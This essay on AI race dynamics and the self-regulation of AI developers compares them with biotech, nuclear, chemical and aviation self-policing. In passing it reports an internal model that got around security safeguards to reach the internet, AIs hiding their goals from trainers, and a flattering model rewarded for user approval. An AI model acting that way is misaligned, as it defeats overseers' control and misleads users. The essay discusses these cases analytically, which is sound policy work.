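Here p is a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. The company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone defects, and d if both defect. Askell and colleagues infer that five things make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger shared gain from cooperating, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates when others defect, a smaller gain for one that defects when others cooperate, and a worse result when everyone defects.

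Trust alone is not enough. In the invented game with L = 1, no value of p satisfies the condition, so a developer would choose haste even if it were certain that its rival would be careful. Trust becomes decisive when each developer does best by matching its rival's choice of care or haste. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates where this happens in a simplified race whose players either always develop safely or never do. If the maximum risk of disaster from unsafe development is below about 52%, only unsafe play is stable. Above about 92%, only safe play is stable. In between, both are stable, and players who expect each other to develop safely can continue to do so.

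So the companies have to change the payoffs. They can share safety research, which makes it easier to be careful. They can also promise to help a rival instead of racing it. OpenAI made such a promise in 2018, saying that if a safety-conscious project came close to building advanced AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Promises like this make losing the race less harmful for everyone.

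Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on competition to reward care. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism needs no regulator, but it works for practices that recruits and customers can see and care about. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads the field, but that leading speeds the field up.

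Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies can cooperate only if they can check on each other, and that it may be unclear whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Companies must also expect to deal with each other again, so that one that cheats has to fear retaliation. If AI progress is very rapid, the race becomes more like a single round and this deterrent weakens. In a fast takeoff, private cooperation would therefore fare no better than Hibbard's regulator.

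Cooperation among developers also depends partly on the state. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces together make unsafe products expensive for their makers. Competition law can also hinder cooperation, since rivals who meet to agree on limits may look like a cartel.

Checking on rivals may be getting more practical. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among research, safety work and customers, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. A company could then slow its research and see whether its rivals had done the same.

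### One company slows down

Anthropic tried restraint without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

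*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. This also suggests that Anthropic may lose less of its competitive position than one would expect from a six-week delay.

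The decision could still make the next model safer by allowing six more weeks of work on security and alignment, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a sham.

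Amodei announced a second measure, which may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model and found that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days. They explain that researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

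OpenAI has also slowed down, though under different circumstances. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies have therefore shown that they will give up some competitive advantage for safety, which we would not expect if they were purely racing.

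Such restraint may achieve much less without the other companies. In Gan's main scenario, one of the three companies cuts its capabilities research almost to nothing. Its rivals respond by reducing the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound all three companies, and it requires the one company to give up far more than a six-week delay would.

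Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power AI companies devote to capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the runaway stage of AI progress by about a year. They think a year would probably still be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use it to prepare a more durable agreement. Amodei has concluded that only a law can make every company comply.

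## What do defenders of self-regulation by researchers answer?

The best case for relying on researchers is that a law can enforce only what people know how to write down, and in 2003 nobody knew how to write down what makes an advanced AI safe. If an AI will be safe only when its builder understands it deeply, inspectors and fines can't supply that understanding. The public then has to hope that people who have it build advanced AI first. Yudkowsky argued along these lines in his reply to Hibbard on 10 May 2003.

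### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought that few people want to destroy the world on purpose. He feared those who would do it by accident, because their AI didn't do what they thought they had told it to. He put Hibbard's companies and generals in this group. He thought an organisation that tried to build an AI for profit or conquest would lose control of it, and so would not take over the world.

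From this he concluded that there was "nothing to fight over". An AI that will shape the distant future should not be limited to the morality of the time it was built. He pointed out that the United States had denied the vote to women and black people in 1900, and he expected later generations to find the morals of 2003 just as barbaric. A safe AI therefore had to be able to improve morally, as people and societies do, and it had to represent the whole species. Anyone who knew how to give an AI any values could give it these. He thought that devising a fair procedure was easy but making an AI that worked was very hard, and that people who could not do the hard part were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He doubted that anyone who could do it would use it for something "so small and mean" as private gain.

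He did not think anyone could enforce safety either. He wrote that he would be astonished if he could get people to understand his method even with their wholehearted cooperation, and he saw no chance of imposing it on a builder who opposed it. He also thought rules would not protect a builder who was willing but ignorant. He could imagine rules so simple that anybody could follow them and be safe, but he could not write them. Any guidelines he could write would protect only a researcher who understood enough to have written them without help.

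He expected rival builders capable of making a safe AI to understand the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of trap that the two hasty developers fell into in the invented race above. He thought such people could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. But those two developers understand their situation perfectly, and understanding it doesn't let them check on each other.

### The six assumptions

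Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required. Hibbard took them one by one the next day.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding the long-term effects of what one does. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on computing resources and on efficient algorithms. Powerful organisations will get hold of the essential algorithms. |
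| No AI will rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind. AIs enter society a bit at a time. | He asked where this came from, and pointed to what his book says about training young AIs and about how AIs evolve. |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | The public expects government workers to do this for nuclear energy. Regulating AI will not be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
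| Officials can understand the features of an AI over which society and its builders disagree, and public control of those features is worth more than the builders' greater competence. | Some organisations will want AIs with harmful values. An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

Yudkowsky rejected all six, but he conceded that he might regard the whole matter as "ordinary politics" if an AI could not rapidly improve itself and officials could understand the features in dispute. So he and Hibbard disagreed mainly about what AI would be like, and much less about whether governments deserve trust. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the mailing list whom Hibbard quoted on 26 May, likewise thought the real division was between people who expected a fast takeoff and people who expected a gradual one.

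Besides the comparison with nuclear power, Hibbard was confident in inspectors because he believed that an AI's safety depends on the values that reward its learning, and that nobody needs to follow its detailed thoughts. He wanted to reward AIs for human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. He also wanted the public to monitor the people who taught young AIs, and to screen them the way people who control major weapons are screened.

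A reward can be easy to inspect and still train the wrong behaviour, however. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that aims to make people smile and does so by paralysing their faces into permanent smiles. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was a mild real case. An inspector who read only its reward, which included users' approval, might well have passed it, but would have had a better chance of noticing the flattery by testing the finished model.

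### Which of the replies still hold

Large companies now train AI systems with enormous computing power and an imperfect understanding of how the systems work. Yudkowsky warned of this possibility in the same email. He worried that people with the largest computers might "brute-force" AI with "truly insane amounts of computing power" without understanding what they were doing, and he added that nobody could brute-force safety.

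That was a good forecast, and it supports his claim that the main danger is accident. It also undermines his 2001 assumption that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. If computing power can substitute for understanding, the leading project may simply be the richest. One of the assumptions he attributed to Hibbard is now close to true, since the leading developers train broadly similar networks and are seldom more than a few months apart.

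The danger of accidents is also a poor argument against regulation, because regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants spend most of their time overseeing builders who mean no harm.

The claim that there is "nothing to fight over" has held up worst. Yudkowsky pictured a builder as having either complete control over an AI's values, along with the wisdom to use it fairly, or no control at all. Companies have instead gained partial control. They can shift a model's opinions and manners but can't guarantee its behaviour. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, which required no deep theory of how minds work.

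Yudkowsky could fairly reply that Grok is not the kind of AI he meant, and his claim may still be true of a superintelligence that nobody can steer. But people with partial control of AI have plenty to fight over before such a system exists. He also gave no real argument that a person skilled enough to build a safe AI would be good enough to make it fair. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", a common premise in arguments that AI is dangerous, holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. The thesis doesn't automatically apply to humans, who resemble each other far more than they resemble AIs. Still, many brilliant people have served narrow causes.

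Yudkowsky was right that nobody can force an unwilling developer to build AI well. But a government can forbid the developer to build it at all, which requires neither cooperation nor a theory of safe AI. Some rules can also help developers who don't know how to align a superintelligence, because they can still guard their models against theft, keep untested models off the internet and report accidents. These precautions fall far short of the guarantee Yudkowsky wanted, and later that month, as quoted by Hibbard, he was still challenging supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule that would help. But if nobody knows how to write a rule that would make AI safe, developers can't write one for themselves either.

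### Changing what researchers want

Later defenders of relying on researchers tried to spread good values among them rather than assume that skill would bring those values with it. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California. The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Under one, development teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Under another, superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity rather than a single state or organisation. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed. The principles included no inspections or penalties, so they work only through signatories' consciences and their wish for their colleagues' respect.

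In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, distinguishes "extrinsic" measures, which impose constraints or incentives on researchers from outside, from "intrinsic" measures, which make researchers want to build beneficial AI. People who propose extrinsic measures usually assume that designers don't want to choose beneficial designs, so the measures need inspectors and punishments. Intrinsic measures include cultivating social norms among researchers, choosing messengers they respect, framing beneficial AI in appealing ways and stigmatizing harmful AI.

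Baum's main point is that a rule's success can depend on how the people under it react. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs succeed with hardly any enforcement. By contrast, some people believe a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burnt flags, because burning one would become a protest against censorship. An AI law that researchers saw as ignorant or insulting might backfire in the same way.

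The flag example is a guess about a ban that doesn't exist, and the dog example somewhat favours legislation, because it shows a law and a norm working together. Baum does not oppose regulation, but he thinks intrinsic measures are at least as important as extrinsic ones and that regulators should study the social psychology of AI researchers before they write rules. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes the norm he wants. It contrasts an "intellectualist" faction, which develops AI for intellectual reasons, with a "societalist" one, which develops it for society's benefit, and Baum wants more researchers to join the societalists.

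In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) similarly warned that regulation may fail if developers follow only the letter of the law and privately see it as an annoying hindrance. Governments may therefore have to persuade a large group of researchers as well as pass a law.

Norms have two weaknesses that Baum's distinction doesn't remove. Employers still decide what to build, and if 95% of a field accepts a norm, the other 5% are still free to ignore it. But norms influence behavior where inspectors can't, such as in a private conversation in which one engineer tells another that a test result looks wrong.

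### Expecting a solution

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington, argued against any delay to AI research. Bostrom had urged delay until researchers solved the "control problem" of how to control what a superintelligence would do. Agar thinks Bostrom ran together two claims, that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone, and that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. Agar accepts the first claim but argues that the second does not follow from it, and that Bostrom's stories about clever machines escaping from their guards support only the first.

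Agar then separates unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they can't. In 2015 the best Tesla could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody could yet build a 600-kilometre battery in January 2016, city planners could sensibly count on getting one, because battery designers only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing. But it would be irrational to build cages for a live Tyrannosaurus in the hope that someone will invent a time machine. Agar puts the control problem in the first group because he expects progress in AI itself to supply the solution.

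His reason is that agency, the ability to form plans and carry them out, comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expected the first AIs with goals of their own to be similarly clumsy, so that people would notice bad goals and correct them, as parents correct a child. For example, if a machine built to study the causes of cancer developed the goal of giving people cancer, people would notice when it suddenly recommended tobacco and sunbeds. He also expected many AIs of differing ability to restrain any rogue among them.

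The battery prediction came true within six years, when the American carmaker Lucid began selling a car with a range of more than 800 kilometres. Much of Agar's picture of AI has also held up. AI agents arrived gradually, the early ones were clumsy, and developers have found and fixed many of their faults. However, he assumed that programmers could "rewrite any offending lines of code", but a neural network has no such lines. Developers have to retrain the model and then test whether the fault is gone.

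Sotala and Yampolskiy had already raised a more serious difficulty, which is that an AI with the wrong goals might pretend to behave well while people were educating it, and might conceal its goals far better than a human could. Agar's cancer machine gives itself away only because it is bad at deception. OpenAI noticed what its model had done in the security breach of September 2026, as Agar would have predicted. It then delayed training its most powerful models, which would be unnecessary if his argument were right.

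AI control also differs from batteries in timing, because drivers can wait five years for a better battery, but control that arrives five years after superintelligence may be useless. Agar answers that any delay in AI progress also delays the solution, but this holds only if research on capability and control has to advance together. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss the alternative, "differential intellectual progress", which means putting work that reduces risk ahead of work that increases it. They admit that people often can't tell the two kinds of work apart.

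Agar could make a better defence, that researchers learn how to control AI by studying capable systems. Readers on the forum LessWrong made this argument when they discussed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*. One reader knew of no good engineering done without feedback from failures, and so expected people to learn almost nothing during a 30-year pause. This is a strong objection to a very long pause, but a much weaker one to a delay of months or a year, because researchers would still have the newest models to study.

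Agar compares the remaining risk to that of a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is worth it for the benefits. His main example of a benefit is CanceRx, a proposed system that would search vast amounts of patient data for patterns in how cancers respond to treatment. The LessWrong reader pressed the same point much harder, arguing that someone who thinks only superintelligence can conquer ageing will expect a 30-year ban to result in 1.9 to 3.8 billion avoidable deaths.

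Both arguments depend on how much of the benefit needs the dangerous kind of AI. CanceRx finds patterns and could exist without superintelligence, so it does little to justify the risk of building one. The claim about ageing would justify much more risk if true, but nobody has shown that medicine needs superintelligence for this. The jogger also risks only his own life, while researchers building a superintelligence would risk other people's.

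### What insiders know

Developers have a clear advantage over outsiders because they see a new model long before the public does and can change an internal rule in days, while a legislature may take years. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who favour regulation, concede that legislation tends to lag behind technology. They also report Goertzel's objection that no clear line divides ordinary AI from general AI, so it would be hard to write a law that specifies when it applies. The alternatives to regulation they describe include legal scholar John McGinnis's proposal that government fund research on safe AI instead of regulating development, and Goertzel's preference for developing AI in the open.

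But a company can weaken its rules as fast as it can improve them, and it is most tempted to do so when a rule becomes expensive. Google, for example, needed no one's permission to delete its promise about weapons. Outsiders can also obtain much of what insiders know. In May 2003, Hibbard proposed requiring designers to satisfy regulators that their designs were safe, so that officials wouldn't have to work everything out alone. He dismissed the idea that government employees are too stupid for this as "just an ignorant prejudice", and cited the Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bombs.

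In 2026, people who want to leave developers free tend to attack particular laws rather than praise researchers' wisdom. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, supports a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws limiting AI development but leave states' general consumer protection laws in place. The letter warns that a badly designed law in one state could stifle AI across the country and perhaps the world. This is a reasonable objection to having 50 different sets of rules, but it is equally an argument for a single national set. If Congress overrode the state laws and passed no safety rules of its own, safety would depend mostly on the companies' own rules.

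Others don't particularly trust the companies but have given up on governments. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a widespread belief that AI treaties and national AI laws are impossible and that law is no longer the right way to control AI. In response, it lists places that have passed such laws within three years, including the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The list shows that governments can pass AI laws, though not whether those laws work.

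### How Yudkowsky came to demand a law

Opinion among people worried about superintelligence had begun to shift toward regulation well before governments acted. Sotala and Yampolskiy, whose 2015 survey lists MIRI as an affiliation, named regulation among the most promising proposals for the medium term, along with merging humans with machines and several ways of confining or weakening an AI. They thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes and noted that governments had brought many other technologies under international regulation. They called themselves "generally supportive of regulation" but admitted they did not know which kind would work best.

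Yudkowsky took longer, and in 2016 he still saw no way for a law to delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. According to the science journalist John Horgan's interview with him that year, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, his ideal was a secret research project on an island, with pay to match the best hedge funds, where people could work on general AI without their publications bringing the end of the world closer. This plan still relied on the right researchers, and he gave it roughly zero chance of happening.

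By March 2023, Yudkowsky was calling for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. In his *Time* article, he proposed that states shut down the large computer clusters, track every specialised AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. As a last resort, they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

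MIRI has since worked on how such a halt could be carried out. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented MIRI's proposal for a treaty and an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict some research. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a halt to the general public in their book the same year. Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. He condemned such attacks as both wrong and useless, since "AI would go on" if anything happened to Altman. He wrote that only state force "that has the shape of law" could solve the problem, meaning force that applies to everyone and that people can predict and avoid.

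In 2003 he thought everything depended on who built the first powerful AI and how well they understood it. By 2026, as that remark shows, he thought replacing one of the most prominent builders would make no difference.

Yudkowsky's writings suggest several reasons for the change. He had spent 20 years trying to get people in the industry to take the danger seriously, with little success. In 2023 he wrote that AI capabilities were running vastly ahead of alignment and that "There is no plan." Then friends told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He called this reaction saner than anything he had heard from insiders, and it gave him "a tiny flash of hope". In his view, the public had shown better judgement on this question than he had expected, and the experts had shown worse.

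Hardware probably helped change his mind too, though he doesn't give it as a reason. He had dismissed laws in 2001 and 2016 because computers were everywhere, but the strongest AIs turned out to need billions of dollars' worth of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. In the 2026 essay he argues that a ban on smuggling chips into secret data centres would add very little to what ordinary people are forbidden to do. He compares it to the control of nuclear weapons, which slowed their spread for decades without a world dictatorship, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought that impossible.

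Yudkowsky still holds much of what he believed in 2003. He expects catastrophe to come by accident, thinks the builders will get only one chance, and sees no sense in fighting over who owns a superintelligence, which in 2023 he called a technology that "can have no true owner". He never came to believe that officials could certify an AI as safe. In May 2003 he called Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. The halt he now proposes would require Congress to understand very little, because officials would mainly have to find and count chips.

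Yudkowsky now agrees with Hibbard that the public must act through law, but he wants a ban on all superintelligence rather than the agency Hibbard proposed, which would approve safe AI. His case for a total halt depends on his near-certainty that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Lawfare's review of the 2025 book calls that thesis unproven. A reader who shares this doubt can reject the halt and still accept his reasons for no longer relying on developers, since those concern how the industry has behaved and how little it understands the systems it builds.

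## How has self-regulation worked in other hazardous fields?

Biologists, nuclear utilities, chemical companies and aircraft makers have each policed part of their own dangerous work, some with a strong public authority behind them and others with almost none. Their records are a better guide to what self-regulation can do than opinions about AI researchers' character.

### Biologists pause their own experiments

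In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses.

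Nobody inspected laboratories during this moratorium, and no breach came to light. It lasted about seven months, until some 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and to keep a few kinds of experiment off limits.

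The moratorium is a rare case of researchers pausing their work before any accident had happened, but they gave up little by doing so. The field was small, its leaders knew each other, and nobody yet had a product to sell. The researchers would also have been the first to catch any disease they created, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them about lawsuits.

The scientists wanted the government involved from the start. In a 1974 letter, they asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of America's biomedical research, to consider writing guidelines. NIH issued them in June 1976. Universities had to set up biosafety committees, and researchers who broke the rules could lose federal money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding.

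This threat worked only on people who needed the money. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to make human insulin in bacteria flew to a British military laboratory to get the level of containment the American guidelines required. Its competitor Genentech, a privately funded start-up, succeeded first using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines largely didn't cover. While Congress was debating bills to make companies follow the guidelines, many companies said they would do so voluntarily. Congress passed none of the bills, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory within its limits, regardless of who funded it.

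Recombinant DNA research relied on scientists' self-restraint for its first two years, and then on conditions attached to public funding. NIH began to relax the rules within a few years, as the evidence of safety grew. There is no known outbreak from these experiments, but they may have been much less dangerous than Berg feared, so we can't tell from the good record how well the rules would have contained a real hazard.

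### Nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards and called for strict government standards as well. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, kept its powers.

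The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. According to the commission's 2011 report, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks on preparation and review. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan.

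INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in private and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though by 2011 INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Low grades also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer looks at them when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would risk losing that insurance.

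In 1984, the nuclear industry's own inspectors, from INPO, began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them, but the plant closed only after their concerns prompted the government regulator, the NRC, to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

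In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about INPO, Joseph Rees judged this system a surprising success. The utilities were hostages because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Rees also credited the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the small number of companies, and the regulation that limited competition between them. A utility could teach another how to run a safer plant without losing customers to it.

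The National Commission credited INPO with helping to reduce emergency shutdowns and to cut the rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every utility joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the government tightened its own rules after the same accident. Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor vessel's lid.

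The public can't easily judge INPO either, because the institute keeps its grades secret so that plant staff will speak freely. In 1985 a review the utilities had commissioned recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected.

INPO is now struggling to recruit newcomers. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, says it is too early to commit fully before it knows how the NRC will oversee small commercial reactors. The NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chair has defended by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right, that culture depended partly on the NRC's own vigilance.

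### Chemical companies promise to improve

The chemical industry also turned to self-regulation after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, created a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

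Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. It required companies to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress annually and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no threat of punishment behind it. The association could expel a member that persistently fell short, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

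King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used a public database to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

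Members polluted more than comparable companies and did not improve faster. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. At the company level, non-members' annual rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' rate rose by less than 2 points.

King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen". A company could point to the programme when critics complained, and outsiders had trouble telling which members were actually trying.

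The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, members' slower improvement relative to their sectors was no longer statistically significant. However, that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left during those years, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which could have made their performance look worse.

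*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reported a more negative result. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, it estimated that participation in Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. Dirty companies may be more likely to join, which would make the programme look worse than it is, so the study corrected for this by predicting participation from facts such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

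Responsible Care does seem to have prevented accidents, with estimates for the same years ranging from 0.7 to 3 fewer a year for every 100 plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If that's right, the programme worked best where companies already had selfish reasons to be careful.

From 2005 the programme required members to get certification from outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors certify a company's management system, which can be excellent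 on paper without reducing emissions.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still presents the programme as a success. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) lists a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants. It attributes the rise to more facilities reporting. Without figures for non-members, readers can't tell what the programme contributed.

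### Boeing checks aircraft for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Its own engineers cannot check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf while they stay on the manufacturer's payroll. This is partial self-regulation, because the company does much of the checking but the FAA has full legal power over the result.

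For decades the arrangement seemed to work well. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though airlines were flying ten to twenty times as much. In 2011 the National Commission praised the arrangement as a good example of government and industry "sharing" experts.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated it was climbing too steeply. In October 2018 a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157.

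The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's engineers and managers and calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". Democratic staff wrote the report. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the report's main factors, including production pressure, a "culture of concealment" and "conflicted representation" by Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA.

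In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. Good Morning America quotes the House Transportation Committee's preliminary finding that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, which helped it avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. The FAA also sometimes overruled its own experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

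A panel appointed by the Transportation Department defended delegation in January 2020, reporting that the certification system was basically sound and that more FAA involvement would not necessarily have produced a safer plane. Congress nevertheless passed a law that December requiring the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and forbidding manufacturers to interfere with their work.

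The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the agency. But 346 people had already died, and even the prospect of such severe penalties had not made Boeing tell the FAA what it knew.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who tested Responsible Care, later identified three common features of successful programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: outside pressure that can discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and forums for revising the rules. INPO also had few members, and an accident at any one of them could hurt them all.

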